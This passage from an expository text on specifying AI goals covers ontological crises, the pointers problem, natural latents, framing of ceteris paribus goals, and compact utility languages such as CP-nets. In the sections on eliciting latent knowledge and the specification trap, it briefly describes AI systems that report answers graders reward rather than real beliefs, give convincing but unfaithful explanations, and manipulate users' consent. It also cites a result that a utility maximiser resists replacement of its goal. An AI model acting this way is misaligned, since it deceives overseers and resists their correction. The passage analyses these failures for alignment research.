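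That assumption leaves out most of the difficulty. Software can recognise John Smith's face, but the agent's model may contain thousands of quantities about his blood, sleep and gait, and nothing that corresponds to "healthy". A procedure that always matches the word to the closest candidate might return "has no medical appointments". The agent would then keep John Smith away from doctors, and nothing in its calculations would reveal the mistake. An agent that stopped and reported that it had found no match would be safer.

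In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) expects it to become harder to connect a designer's words to an agent's model of the world. Engineers designed most of the world model in Google's self-driving car, so they know which part of it represents a pedestrian. But future systems will learn models more complex than anything in a human mind. Hibbard imagines a company whose AI understands the relationships among billions of customers. The chief executive can't follow any of it and just tells the AI to maximise profits.

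A learned model also leaves things out. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) sorts today's learned world models by six roles, such as predicting, planning and remembering. The role determines what a model's internal state keeps and discards. If a model built for planning discards something the designer cares about, no matching procedure will find it in the model.

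### When the agent replaces its model

An agent may also discover that its goal is written in terms of a wrong model of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where "ontology" means the agent's model. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, leaving it with no way to score outcomes.

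De Blanc's solution is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one and look up the utility there. The translation can be uncertain. If a new state corresponds to old state A with probability 0.7 and old state B with probability 0.3, its utility is 0.7 × *u*(A) + 0.3 × *u*(B).

De Blanc looks for two maps, one from new states to old and one from old to new, that let each model approximate the other's predictions. For example, we can translate a state in the new model into the old model, predict there what happens if the agent moves left, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about what the agent will see. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution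 approximates another, and picks the maps that minimize the total, without using the names of the states.

He tries it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The best result from 10 runs of de Blanc's search program was:

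| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

So the agent still heads for the right end, as most people would expect. But this case is easy because the agent can see when it is at the right end, so the goal could have been "see the right end". If the goal had been to stand in the old cell 2, because a lamp hangs there, the same map would give the new cell 2 a utility of 1 and the new cell 3 a utility of about 0.5. These utilities might reflect a sensible guess about where the lamp is, but if the lamp is in the new cell 3, the agent will stand in the wrong place.

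De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. He leaves continuous models and steps of different lengths to others, and suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

The method has another limit, which more computing power wouldn't remove. New states that translate to the same old state always get the same utility, because the old function can't distinguish between them. Suppose an agent's first model contains only "coffee", and the agent later learns that some coffee is decaffeinated. Both kinds translate to "coffee", so both score 1, even if the owner only wanted the caffeine.

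### Values attached to events

Hibbard and de Blanc both keep the utility function and try to repair its connection to the agent's model. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski instead rejects a view of the function that he calls "reductive utility". On this view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, utility is a function of such worlds, and a computer must be able to calculate that function to any desired accuracy. A function that assigns value to beauty would then have to compute beauty from a description of particles, or of whatever else physics turns out to be about.

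Jeffrey and Bolker's theory avoids this because it values events such as "I have coffee" and needs no complete worlds. Chairs have the same standing as quarks, because the agent infers both from its experience. An agent that learns about atoms can add events involving atoms without rebuilding its goal out of them. The averaging rule that keeps its values consistent is that, if X and Y can't both happen, then

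*U*(X or Y) = [*P*(X) × *U*(X) + *P*(Y) × *U*(Y)] / [*P*(X) + *P*(Y)]

Demski also wants to allow preferences that no program can calculate from a complete history of the world. Suppose pushing a button at least once is worth 10 and never pushing it is worth −10. A program that reads an infinite history can stop when it finds a push, but if there is none, it will search forever.

An agent that values events needs only a probability that it will ever push the button. Suppose that ever pushing it is worth 10 and never pushing it is worth −10. If the agent starts with a 50% chance of never pushing, 25% of pushing on the first day, 12.5% on the second, and so on, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. After one day without a push, the chance of never pushing rises to two thirds and the expected utility falls to about −3.3. After two days it is −6. The agent can calculate these values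 without examining an infinite history, and they give it a reason to push the button at once.

Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that this doesn't always work. In her example, someone picks a program at random and pushes the button on day *n* only if the program halts after *n* steps. Anyone can simulate this day by day, but the probability that the button is ever pushed is Chaitin's constant, which no algorithm can compute. Kosoy also doubts that anybody needs preferences of this kind.

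Kosoy agrees that changing models are a real problem but thinks that a utility function can still work when the model changes. The function would stay defined on a fixed, everyday model containing things like people, and every more detailed theory that the agent considers would have to come with a map back to that model. The map runs in the same direction as de Blanc's, but the agent has it from the start and doesn't have to search for one after its model changes. Demski replies that people don't keep to one everyday model. They might think about a decision as economists, for whom only individual satisfaction counts, and then in terms of good and bad "energy". Reconciling the two takes philosophical work that may never be finished. Kosoy would have an AI learn how people's preferences change over time, and doesn't expect a theory of rationality to predict those changes.

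Demski's proposal removes the need to define coffee in terms of particles, but it doesn't identify which part of a learned model represents coffee. It also doesn't determine the value of new events. Suppose "I have coffee" is worth 1 and the agent learns that 10% of coffee is decaffeinated. Under the averaging rule, both kinds could be worth 1, or decaf could be worth 0 and ordinary coffee about 1.11, so the designer has to choose.

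### Values about things that may not exist

Usually a person has the goal, but a machine has the better model of the world. Wentworth (2020) points out in *The Pointers Problem* that people mostly care about latent variables, which are things they infer rather than observe directly, such as trees or a stranger's happiness. They also care about how these things really are, not just about their own estimates.

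Suppose somebody wants ghosts to be happy, and not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, an AI can find nothing in the world to improve. It will make bad predictions if it adopts her model of the world, but a better model won't contain the thing she values. Wentworth thinks this kind of mismatch, more than the complexity of human values, is the main conceptual barrier to aligning AI.

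Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. An AI might show someone pictures from several possible worlds, one of which contains a genocide that few of the pictures reveal. She will rank that world low only if she notices the mass graves, so the AI may learn that she prefers genocides to be hidden.

Many latent variables correspond to something real, though. An alien with a very different model of the world could still notice that it can learn about other trees by examining one, and so form a concept of a tree like ours. Wentworth wants a general account of when such a correspondence exists and what it is.

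Kosoy replied that de Blanc had already described much the same problem, and that *The Pointers Problem* overlooks that people learn too. A person considers many hypotheses about the world, so her values must already make sense under more than one of them. Kosoy suggests giving an AI the person's starting beliefs as well as her utility function, so that its choices are reasonable from her point of view. The AI could still outperform her because it would have better instruments, including computers. Demski (2021), in a follow-up also called *The Pointers Problem*, distinguishes the mismatch between models from the task of learning what people value and from the danger that an AI will manipulate them. Solving the mismatch would not solve the other two problems.

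Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, made progress on the question of when concepts carry over. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever he uses, exactly when it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once she knows the variable, neither observation gives her any further information about the other.
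- Redundancy: either observation is enough by itself to work out the variable.

Temperature is their standard example. In a gas that has settled to an even temperature, the temperature can be determined from any large enough portion, and once it is known, the details of one portion don't help predict the details of another. The redundancy condition is necessary because Bob might use one of the observations as his latent variable, and Alice's variable would then have to be recoverable from that observation alone. If the conditions hold only approximately, the result does too.

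This suggests that de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent might handle its crisis quite well. John Smith's health is a harder case. A blood test and a walking test each give some evidence about it, but neither is enough to determine it alone, so health isn't a natural latent over those two observations. Wentworth and Lorell note that sometimes no natural latent exists. Their guarantee also requires the agents to agree in their predictions about the observations, and an AI that predicts much better than its owner may make different predictions.

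A designer might try to skip the matching by training the AI to answer questions in her own terms and using its answers as the score. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an AI that reports its real beliefs, even if all the feedback during training is correct. In the paper's example, an AI receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather, including whether the sun was shining. The developers have no measurements of sunshine, so their feedback can't depend on it directly. An AI that reports its real beliefs may behave exactly like one that gives whatever answer the developers would mark as correct. Such training might still produce an honest AI, and the theorem doesn't cover methods that inspect the AI's internal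 workings.

### Concepts that split after the designer encodes them

In the cases so far, someone's model of the world changed but the world did not. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that an AI also changes the world its goal applies to, so any fixed encoding of values will fail to fit situations that the AI itself brings about. He calls this the "extended frame problem". The original frame problem is how a reasoning program can work out what an action leaves unchanged. Spizzirri distinguishes the extended problem from the familiar one that new data differ from old data, because he thinks the concepts themselves change.

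One of his examples is transparency. When developers train a system to be transparent, they mean it should explain its reasoning clearly. Later the system learns to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer. "Transparency" could now mean clarity or faithfulness, and the encoding doesn't specify which. Consent becomes ambiguous in a similar way. An assistant learns to get explicit approval before acting, and then becomes so close to its users that they approve things they would otherwise have refused.

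Spizzirri argues that continually updating the encoding "turns a static trap into a moving trap", because each new version is open to the next split. In the case of transparency, he adds, new ratings won't help because the people giving them can't reliably tell a faithful explanation from a merely convincing one.

Two examples can't show that every encoding will fail, and a concept like temperature seems fairly safe. The examples are also less novel than Spizzirri suggests. People knew long before AI that someone can give a clear but false account of their own reasons, and courts have long set aside gifts obtained through undue influence, even when the giver signed the papers. A careful designer could have asked for faithful explanations and unmanipulated consent from the start. The raters' difficulty is a lack of evidence, like the missing sunshine measurements. Anyone who can state the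 difference between a clear explanation and a faithful one already has both concepts, and can look for better evidence than a rater's impression.

Spizzirri's general worry is still reasonable, because some future distinctions will be ones nobody has thought of, just as the agent that knew only "coffee" had no concept of decaf. But updating can cope with these only if it is fast enough. If a company revises its definition of consent every six months, the definition will usually be good enough when a new kind of manipulation takes five years to spread, but not when it takes a week. Spizzirri doesn't estimate either rate.

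The agent must also accept the update. Hibbard proves, under some assumptions, that an agent maximising a utility function will not choose to replace it, because it judges any replacement by the function it already has. So the designer has to provide for revision from the start. For the consent example, she could use a proposal from Hibbard's later book, where the agent evaluates outcomes at one time from the standpoint of people at another time. If the assistant had to satisfy its users as they were before they grew attached to it, it would gain nothing by cultivating their approval.

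Spizzirri accepts that "partial and iterative specification" of processes and constraints may work in practice. He would rather let an AI's values develop through interaction, somewhat as a child's do, but concedes that its developers would still have to specify training environments and criteria for success. If one criterion were that the AI respects consent, the developers would still have to decide what counts as consent.

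## When the worth of one thing depends on another

A designer may know exactly what "wearing a raincoat" means, and her robot may always detect whether she has one on, but whether she wants to wear it still depends on the weather. A utility function has to state how her preference changes with the weather.

People usually leave such conditions unspoken when they state their goals. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) quotes the philosopher Hansson, who told his wife that a round table would be better than a square one. He meant only that a round table beats a square one of about the same height, wood and price. Philosophers call this a preference *ceteris paribus*, or "other things being equal".

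*Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) uses the idea to define a goal. It calls a statement a goal if making it true, while everything else stays the same, never makes the outcome worse. The goal is strict if making it true also sometimes makes the outcome better. Planning programs of that time treated a goal as a condition to bring about, such as a hungry monkey having bananas. The new definition holds everything else the same because outcomes in which the monkey has bananas also differ in other ways, such as how long it took to get them and whether it slipped on a peel, so many of them are worse than many outcomes without bananas.

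The older view remained popular. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, looked at 67 papers from three planning conferences in the 1990s and found that 55 defined success as simply reaching the goal. They had shown that maximising the chance of success is the same as maximising expected utility only for the all-or-nothing function described earlier.

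### The raincoat

"Other things being equal" has no definite meaning until somebody lists the other things. Wellman and Doyle show this with three statements, "I am wearing a raincoat", "I am out in the rain" and "My dog has no fleas". The speaker prefers to have a dog without fleas and to stay out of the rain. He prefers to wear a raincoat if he is out in the rain, but not otherwise.

Suppose outcomes differ only in whether someone has fleas, is in the rain, and is wearing a raincoat. Then "no fleas" and "not in the rain" are goals. Wearing a raincoat isn't a goal, and neither is going without one, because a raincoat makes a wet day better and a dry day worse.

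Wellman and Doyle then describe the same outcomes differently. They drop "I am out in the rain" and add two other statements, which appear in the last two columns below. (The table leaves out the dog.)

| Outcome | Raincoat | Raincoat and no rain | No raincoat and no rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raincoat, in the rain | yes | no | no |
| No raincoat, in the rain | no | no | no |
| Raincoat, no rain | yes | yes | no |
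| No raincoat, no rain | no | no | yes |

Each outcome still has its own pattern of answers, so the new description loses no information. But now only the top two rows differ in the "Raincoat" column and nowhere else. The only comparison that keeps other things equal is between wearing and not wearing a raincoat in the rain, so wearing one has become a goal. If the two added statements had been about being in the rain instead, the only such comparison would have been on a dry day, and *not* wearing a raincoat would have been the goal.

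Wellman and Doyle call such a division of the outcomes into attributes a framing. They prove that a goal remains a goal if we hold more things fixed, since that only removes comparisons. They also prove that if, under some framing, neither a statement nor its opposite is a strict goal, then either the statement never affects preference, or it is a strict goal under some framings and its opposite is a strict goal under others.

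They also write that a goal is safe from reframing if it is a goal in an "exact" framing, one in which every combination of answers is possible, but this is too strong. Suppose the speaker minds rain more than fleas, and we describe outcomes by two statements, "my dog has no fleas" and "exactly one of these is true: my dog has no fleas, I am in the rain". All four combinations are possible. But if the second statement stays false, getting rid of the fleas means going out in the rain, so "no fleas" is no longer a goal. We can safely conclude only that a goal remains a goal in a new framing that keeps fixed everything the old one did.

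Few designers would choose such a strange second attribute, but they could much more easily make the raincoat mistake by accident. Someone who imagines only wet days while listing her goals will write down "wear a raincoat", and a system trained only on examples from wet days will learn the same goal.

### Three repairs

Wellman and Doyle suggest three ways to turn the speaker's attitude to raincoats into a proper goal.

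One option is to include the qualification in the statement, as in "I am out of the rain or wearing a raincoat." This excludes only being in the rain without a raincoat. That is the worst of the four possible outcomes, so avoiding it is a goal.

Another approach is to look for a deeper goal that explains the first, such as "I am dry". This is closer to what the speaker cares about, and it also covers umbrellas and bus shelters. But it doesn't explain why he dislikes wearing a raincoat in the sun, so he needs a further goal, such as not being too hot. "I am dry" also has exceptions, since nobody wants to be dry in the bath. Deeper goals usually have fewer exceptions, but he may never reach one that has none.

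The last option is to make the goal conditional by considering only the outcomes in which it rains. Among those, wearing a raincoat is a goal. The designer then needs a separate statement for dry days.

All three repairs specify which outcome is preferred, but not by how much. Wellman and Doyle show that goals alone rank one outcome above another only if the first satisfies every goal that the second does, and the two are the same in every respect the goals don't mention. If one plan leaves the speaker dry but his dog flea-ridden, and another leaves him wet but his dog clean, his goals don't determine which plan is better.

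A planner also cannot always break a goal into parts. Someone may want a left shoe and a right shoe together, but not a left shoe alone. Wellman and Doyle point out that programs that split a combined goal into subgoals may pursue things nobody wants.

### Why separate weights fail

The simplest way to add strengths is to give each statement a weight and sum the weights of the true ones. For the raincoat, that gives *u* = *a*(coat) + *b*(rain), where "coat" is 1 if the speaker wears the raincoat and 0 if not, and "rain" is 1 if it is raining and 0 if not. Putting on the raincoat changes the total by *a*, whatever the weather. So *a* would have to be positive to make him wear it in the rain and negative to make him leave it at home on a dry day, but it can't be both.

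The sum works if we add a term for the combination, usually called an interaction term:

*u* = −1(coat) − 4(rain) + 3(coat and rain)

| | No rain | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| No raincoat | 0 | −4 |
| Raincoat | −1 | −2 |

Taking the raincoat now lowers utility by 1 on a dry day and raises it by 2 on a wet one. The function can also be used to choose when the forecast is uncertain. If the chance of rain is *p*, taking the raincoat has an expected utility of −1 × (1 − *p*) − 2*p* = −1 − *p*, and going without it has an expected utility of −4*p*. The speaker should therefore take the raincoat if the chance of rain is above one third.

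A sum of separate weights can give the wrong utility even if no preference ever reverses. By the standard definition, which Haddawy and Hanks give, an attribute is preferentially independent if the ranking of its values stays the same whatever fixed values the other attributes take. Rain meets this definition because the speaker would rather avoid it with or without a raincoat. But rain lowers his utility by 4 without a raincoat and only 1 with one, so any single weight for rain would be wrong in at least one of these cases.

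Adding up separate weights requires a stronger condition, additive independence. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, define it by gambles: the agent must be indifferent between any two gambles that give each attribute, taken by itself, the same chances. Here are two such gambles:

- An even chance of "raincoat in the rain" or "no raincoat on a dry day", worth 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 0 = −1.
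- An even chance of "raincoat on a dry day" or "no raincoat in the rain", worth 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−4) = −2.5.

Both gambles give a 50% chance of a raincoat and a 50% chance of rain. Adding separate weights for the raincoat and the rain would score the gambles equally, but the speaker much prefers the one in which the raincoat comes with the rain.

Braziunas and Boutilier note that additive models are still by far the most common in practice. Full reversals may also be unusual. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) gives the example of wine, where the better choice depends on the main course, but then assumes that such reversals don't occur, because most decision problems don't have them. That is plausible when an analyst has picked attributes like price and safety, where one direction is always better. The designer of a household robot has less choice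 about her attributes, and many household objects are useful only in the right circumstances.

### Writing the context into the outcome

The raincoat is a problem for sums of weights, but not for utility functions. A utility function scores complete outcomes, so it can give different numbers to "raincoat in the rain" and "raincoat on a dry day". The same approach works for much odder kinds of context, including past events and even which other options were available.

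The economist Amartya Sen described two people whose choices depend on what else is available. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, set out both cases:

- Someone choosing from a small, a medium and a large piece of cake takes the medium one. If there are only the small and medium pieces, she takes the small one. She seems to be avoiding the largest piece out of politeness.
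- Someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea. When the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays at home, because the offer has taught her something about the acquaintance.

No fixed ranking of the three pieces of cake fits the first person's choices. If she ranks medium above small, she should take the medium piece whenever both are available and nothing better is. But we can treat "the medium piece when it is the largest" and "the medium piece when there is a larger one" as separate outcomes with different numbers. We can also separate "tea at a house where tea is the only offer" from "tea at a house that also offers cocaine". Both people then have consistent preferences. The earlier remedy for Allais's choices did the same by treating "nothing, after turning down a sure thing" as a separate outcome.

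### When the theory stops ruling anything out

The trouble is that redescription can make any behaviour consistent. Suppose that someone picks coffee over tea, tea over milk, and milk over coffee, which is the kind of loop that the money pump exploits. We can split each drink in two according to what it was offered with:

| Offer | Chosen outcome, utility 1 | Rejected outcome, utility 0 |
|---|---|---|
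| Coffee or tea | Coffee offered with tea | Tea offered with coffee |
| Tea or milk | Tea offered with milk | Milk offered with tea |
| Milk or coffee | Milk offered with coffee | Coffee offered with milk |

No outcome appears twice, so the loop disappears. The psychologist Amos Tversky, whom Baccelli and Mongin quote, concluded that a theory with no limits on redescription "becomes empty" both as an account of behaviour and as advice. Howard Raiffa, a founder of decision analysis, complained that when the outcomes in Allais's choices are redescribed in this way, "no longer is zero the same as zero". In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović makes this objection to attempts to save the axioms, including transitivity, by describing outcomes more finely.

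The philosopher John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Politeness is a good reason to care whether a piece of cake is the largest. It is hard to think of a good reason to care whether coffee was offered with tea or with milk, so under Broome's rule coffee is the same outcome in both cases, and the preferences form a loop again.

Baccelli and Mongin think this helps only a little. They cite the philosopher James Dreier's objection that a good reason may exist without being the agent's own. For example, someone who takes the small piece of cake by mistake has not been polite. If they had to choose, Baccelli and Mongin would prefer a rule that separates two outcomes only if the agent actually prefers one to the other. But they admit this is hard to check. We can ask someone about the cake, but it is doubtful that a person facing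 Allais's problem would understand the decision theorist's list of redescribed outcomes.

They add that people who redescribe outcomes often do it incompletely. In Allais's problem, the usual redescription adds regret only to the outcome where the gambler wins nothing. But someone who takes the safe prize may also feel regret if they learn that the risky option would have paid more. A designer who counts regret must therefore decide how much it matters in every outcome.

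Others see no fault in the theory. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) argues against Broome that standard decision theory assumes the description of a problem captures everything relevant. On this view, the theory can be used to check whether preferences are consistent under a given description, but not to choose the description. Schwarz would keep the simple rule of expected utility and constrain the utility function instead, though he concedes that this may be inconvenient for some purposes.

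A constraint of this kind can make the cake example informative again. Suppose that the small, medium and large pieces are worth 1, 2 and 3, and that embarrassment always subtracts 1.5 from the value of taking the largest piece on the plate. When offered all three, she takes the medium piece, because it is worth 2 and the large one 1.5. When offered the small and medium, she takes the small piece, because it is worth 1 and the medium one 0.5. We can test the function by offering her only the small and large pieces. It predicts that she will take the large one, because it is worth 1.5 to her and the small one 1.

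Emptiness is also a practical problem for a designer writing her own goals, even though she may distinguish whatever outcomes she likes. If she ranks three drinks in a loop by mistake, the ranking violates the axioms, so she can catch the error. Once every menu has its own outcomes, the loop no longer violates them. She also has to answer many more questions. With ten drinks whose worth doesn't depend on the menu, ten numbers settle every choice. If a drink's worth may depend in any way on what else is on the menu, each drink can appear with 512 different sets of alternatives, and she needs 5,120 numbers.

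### How fast the function grows

Ordinary context causes the same growth in the number of utilities to specify. Suppose the outcomes for a household robot differ in 20 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it is raining, whether the owner has her raincoat and whether the dog has fleas. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations, and each needs a utility. The designer can choose the scale's zero and unit freely, which fixes two of the utilities and leaves 1,048,574 to specify.

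If the attributes simply add, she needs 20 weights and a constant. Fixing the zero and the unit reduces these 21 numbers to 19. There are 190 pairs of attributes, so allowing an interaction term for every pair gives 209. If she could supply a number every ten seconds, it would take her this long:

| What she assumes | Free numbers | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes simply add | 19 | About 3 minutes |
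| Attributes add, and any two may interact | 209 | About 35 minutes |
| Any combination may matter | 1,048,574 | About 364 eight-hour days |

The 209 numbers are no longer enough if the raincoat's owner might also have an umbrella. The raincoat helps her a lot in the rain, but hardly at all if she is already under an umbrella, so the function needs a term for rain, raincoat and umbrella together. Adding a term for every set of three attributes raises the count to 1,349.

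A designer needs a million numbers only in the worst case. The worth of the raincoat doesn't depend on whether the dog has fleas, and most other combinations are just as unrelated. Researchers have developed several compact languages that let a designer write down only the interactions she thinks exist.

### Groups of attributes

The economist Peter Fishburn proposed in 1967 to split the attributes into groups, which may overlap, and to add up a score for each group. AI researchers call this generalised additive independence. For three attributes in two overlapping groups, it looks like this:

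*u*(coat, rain, picnic) = *u*₁(coat, rain) + *u*₂(rain, picnic)

The raincoat and the picnic can each interact with the rain, but not with each other. Fishburn proved that utility can be written as a sum of one term per group of attributes exactly when the agent is indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probability to every combination of values within each group. If every attribute is its own group, the sum is the ordinary additive model, and if all the attributes are in one group, it is the full table of a million numbers.

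Grouping attributes can greatly reduce how many numbers are needed to specify a utility function. Braziunas and Boutilier tested their method on a car-rental problem with 26 attributes, each with two to nine possible values, which gives 61,917,364,224 possible configurations. With 13 groups of at most five attributes, 378 numbers are enough.

In exchange, the separate scores lose their meaning. If we add 5 to *u*₁ from the raincoat table whenever it rains, and subtract 5 from *u*₂ whenever it rains, every total stays the same, so the robot behaves as before. But *u*₁ now gives 1 to standing in the rain without a raincoat and 0 to a dry day without one. Anyone checking *u*₁ alone would think the owner likes getting wet. Braziunas and Boutilier describe this as utility flowing from one group to another through the attributes they share.

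So before the machine runs, people can check the numbers only if they look at overlapping groups together, or if the designer follows a fixed convention for dividing the total.

### Weighted goals

Another language lists statements and gives each one a number. An outcome's utility is the sum of the numbers for the statements true in it. *Representing Utility Functions via Weighted Goals* (Uckelman, Chevaleyre and colleagues, 2009) calls each statement with its number a weighted goal. The raincoat function has three weighted goals: −1 for "coat", −4 for "rain" and 3 for "coat and rain".

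Statements can also use "or" and "not", which sometimes keeps the list short. Suppose that a household gets a value of 2 from having one umbrella and 3 from having two, and that a third adds nothing. With umbrellas A, B and C, five weighted goals express this:

- "A or B or C": 2
- "A and B": 1
- "A and C": 1
- "B and C": 1
- "A and B and C": −2

With all three umbrellas, the sum is 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 3.

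How much the language can express depends on which goals it allows. If each goal concerns a single attribute, the result is a sum of separate weights, which has the raincoat problem. If goals can join any number of attributes with "and", every utility function can be written with exactly one set of weights. The designer can find them by working up from the smallest combinations. The weight for "coat and rain" is that outcome's utility minus the weights already assigned: −2 − (−1) − (−4) = 3. In the worst case there are as many weights as outcomes, so the list is short only if most weights are zero.

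If statements can also include "not", a designer can write the same function in several ways. For example, she could give −1 to "coat and not rain", −4 to "rain and not coat" and −2 to "coat and rain". The robot would behave the same, even though the weight on "coat and rain" has changed from 3 to −2. So a weight by itself doesn't measure how much somebody cares about the statement it is attached to.

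Scoring a given outcome is easy because the machine only has to check which statements are true, but finding the best outcome may be hard. Uckelman and colleagues show that the difficulty of finding it ranges from linear, where the work grows in proportion to the length of the list, to NP-complete. No known method solves every NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Uckelman and Endriss conclude in *Preference Representation with Weighted Goals* that no version of the language can express everything while also being as short as possible and trivial to compute with.

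### Rankings instead of numbers

Boutilier and colleagues avoid numbers altogether. In a CP-net, short for "conditional preference network", the designer lists for each attribute the other attributes that can affect her preference about it, which they call its parents. She then ranks the attribute's values for each combination of its parents' values, other things being equal. The whole raincoat net is:

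- Rain: no rain is better than rain.
- Raincoat, if it rains: wearing one is better than not.
- Raincoat, if it doesn't rain: not wearing one is better.

With 20 yes-or-no attributes and at most three parents each, each attribute's table has at most 2^3 = 8 rows, so the whole net has at most 160 rows. Each row contains only a ranking of two values, which most people can give without thinking about gambles.

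To find the best outcome, the machine starts with the attributes that have no parents and gives each its best value. It then moves down the network, choosing the best value for each attribute given the values of its parents. This takes time proportional to the number of attributes, as long as no attribute is directly or indirectly its own parent. The method also works if some values are already fixed. Boutilier and colleagues describe a system for displaying medical records, in which a physician writes a CP-net of preferences about when to show each scan, graph or note. As a reader opens and closes items, the system treats those choices as fixed and chooses the best display for the rest.

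The raincoat net even ranks all four outcomes. From worst to best, they are a wet day without a raincoat, a wet day with one, a dry day with one and a dry day without. Each step changes one attribute for the better. But the net gives no numbers, and a ranking alone isn't enough to decide whether to take the raincoat when the chance of rain is 40%, as with the walker's umbrella.

In larger nets, even the ranking is usually incomplete. One of the dinner examples from Boutilier and colleagues has these preferences:

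- Meat is better than fish for the main course.
- Fish soup is better before meat, and vegetable soup before fish.
- White wine is better with fish soup, and red with vegetable soup.

The best dinner is fish soup, white wine and meat. But the net doesn't rank "vegetable soup, white wine and meat" against "vegetable soup, red wine and fish". The first has the better main course but the wrong soup and wine for it, while the second has only the wrong main course. A cook who can't serve the best dinner may therefore get no guidance on what to serve instead.

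Some comparisons that a CP-net does settle may surprise the person who wrote it. Someone who says "I prefer fish soup, and I like the wine to match the soup" might write a net with fish soup ranked first and wine depending on soup. Because the net's preferences hold other things being equal, it ranks fish soup with red wine, which don't match, above vegetable soup with red wine, which do. If she cares more about the match than about the soup, this ranking is wrong, because her preference for fish soup depends on the wine. Boutilier and colleagues note that the preference for a parent (here, the soup) always takes priority over the preference for its child (the wine).

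Indifference causes a related problem. Suppose that somebody doesn't mind whether her shoes are black or brown but wants her belt to match. If she writes that the two shoe colours are equally good, other things being equal, the net contradicts itself:

1. Black shoes with a black belt beat black shoes with a brown belt, because the belt matches.
2. Black shoes with a brown belt are as good as brown shoes with a brown belt, because only the shoes differ.
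3. Brown shoes with a brown belt beat brown shoes with a black belt.
4. Brown shoes with a black belt are as good as black shoes with a black belt, so that outfit would have to be better than itself.

A utility function can express the wish for matching shoes and belt by giving 1 to a match and 0 to a mismatch. To express it in a CP-net (conditional preference network), someone has to treat shoes and belt as one combined attribute, or make each the other's parent, so that the preferred choice of each depends on the other.

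Comparing two outcomes can also take a lot of computation. The machine must look for a chain of single changes, each an improvement, that leads from one outcome to the other. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) reports that this is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every NP-complete problem, even in nets without loops, where no attribute depends on itself directly or indirectly. Some special cases are easy. If loops are allowed, *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) proves that comparing outcomes is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Checking whether such a net contradicts itself is equally hard. The proofs use problems from automated planning, where a program also looks for a sequence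 of steps from one state to another.

So weighted goals make it easy to compare two outcomes but can make the best one hard to find, and CP-nets do the reverse:

| Language | What the designer supplies | Finding the best outcome | Comparing two outcomes | What she gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised additive independence | A table of numbers for each group | Requires a search | Add the scores | Interactions across groups, and scores that mean something alone |
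| Weighted goals | A number for each statement | Linear to NP-complete | Add the weights | Any interaction that she doesn't list |
| CP-nets without loops | A ranking for each context | Linear | NP-hard in general | Strengths, attitudes to risk and some comparisons |

### Getting the numbers from people

Even a compact utility function requires someone to state their preferences. Haddawy and Hanks call it daunting to elicit preferences over all gambles on all outcomes. People also have trouble weighing more than five or six attributes at once, according to earlier research cited in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012). Asking someone to compare two rental cars, each described by 26 attributes, is therefore close to useless.

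Their solution is to ask mostly about one group at a time, while holding its neighbours at a default value. In the raincoat and picnic example, the interviewer tells the owner to assume there is no picnic. The best case for the raincoat group is then a dry day without a raincoat, and the worst is a wet day without one. The interviewer describes a gamble between these two cases and asks what chance of the best case would make the gamble as good as a wet day with a raincoat. With the utilities above, the answer is 50%, and for a dry day with a raincoat it is 75%. The owner doesn't have to think about the robot's other 17 attributes, because these answers don't depend on them.

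Local answers don't show how much one group matters compared with another, so the owner must also answer questions about complete outcomes, two for each group. The car-rental problem has 13 groups, so it needs 26 of these questions, or 13 if the default is also the worst outcome.

Since few people can name an exact probability, Braziunas and Boutilier suggest four types of question that need only a yes or no:

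| | Against another outcome | Against a gamble |
|---|---|---|
| One group of attributes | Is a wet day with a raincoat better than a dry day with one? | Is a wet day with a raincoat better than a 40% chance of the best case, with the worst case otherwise? |
| Complete outcomes | Is the default car with its best engine better than the default car with its best seats? | Is the default car with its best engine better than a 40% chance of the best car, with the worst car otherwise? |

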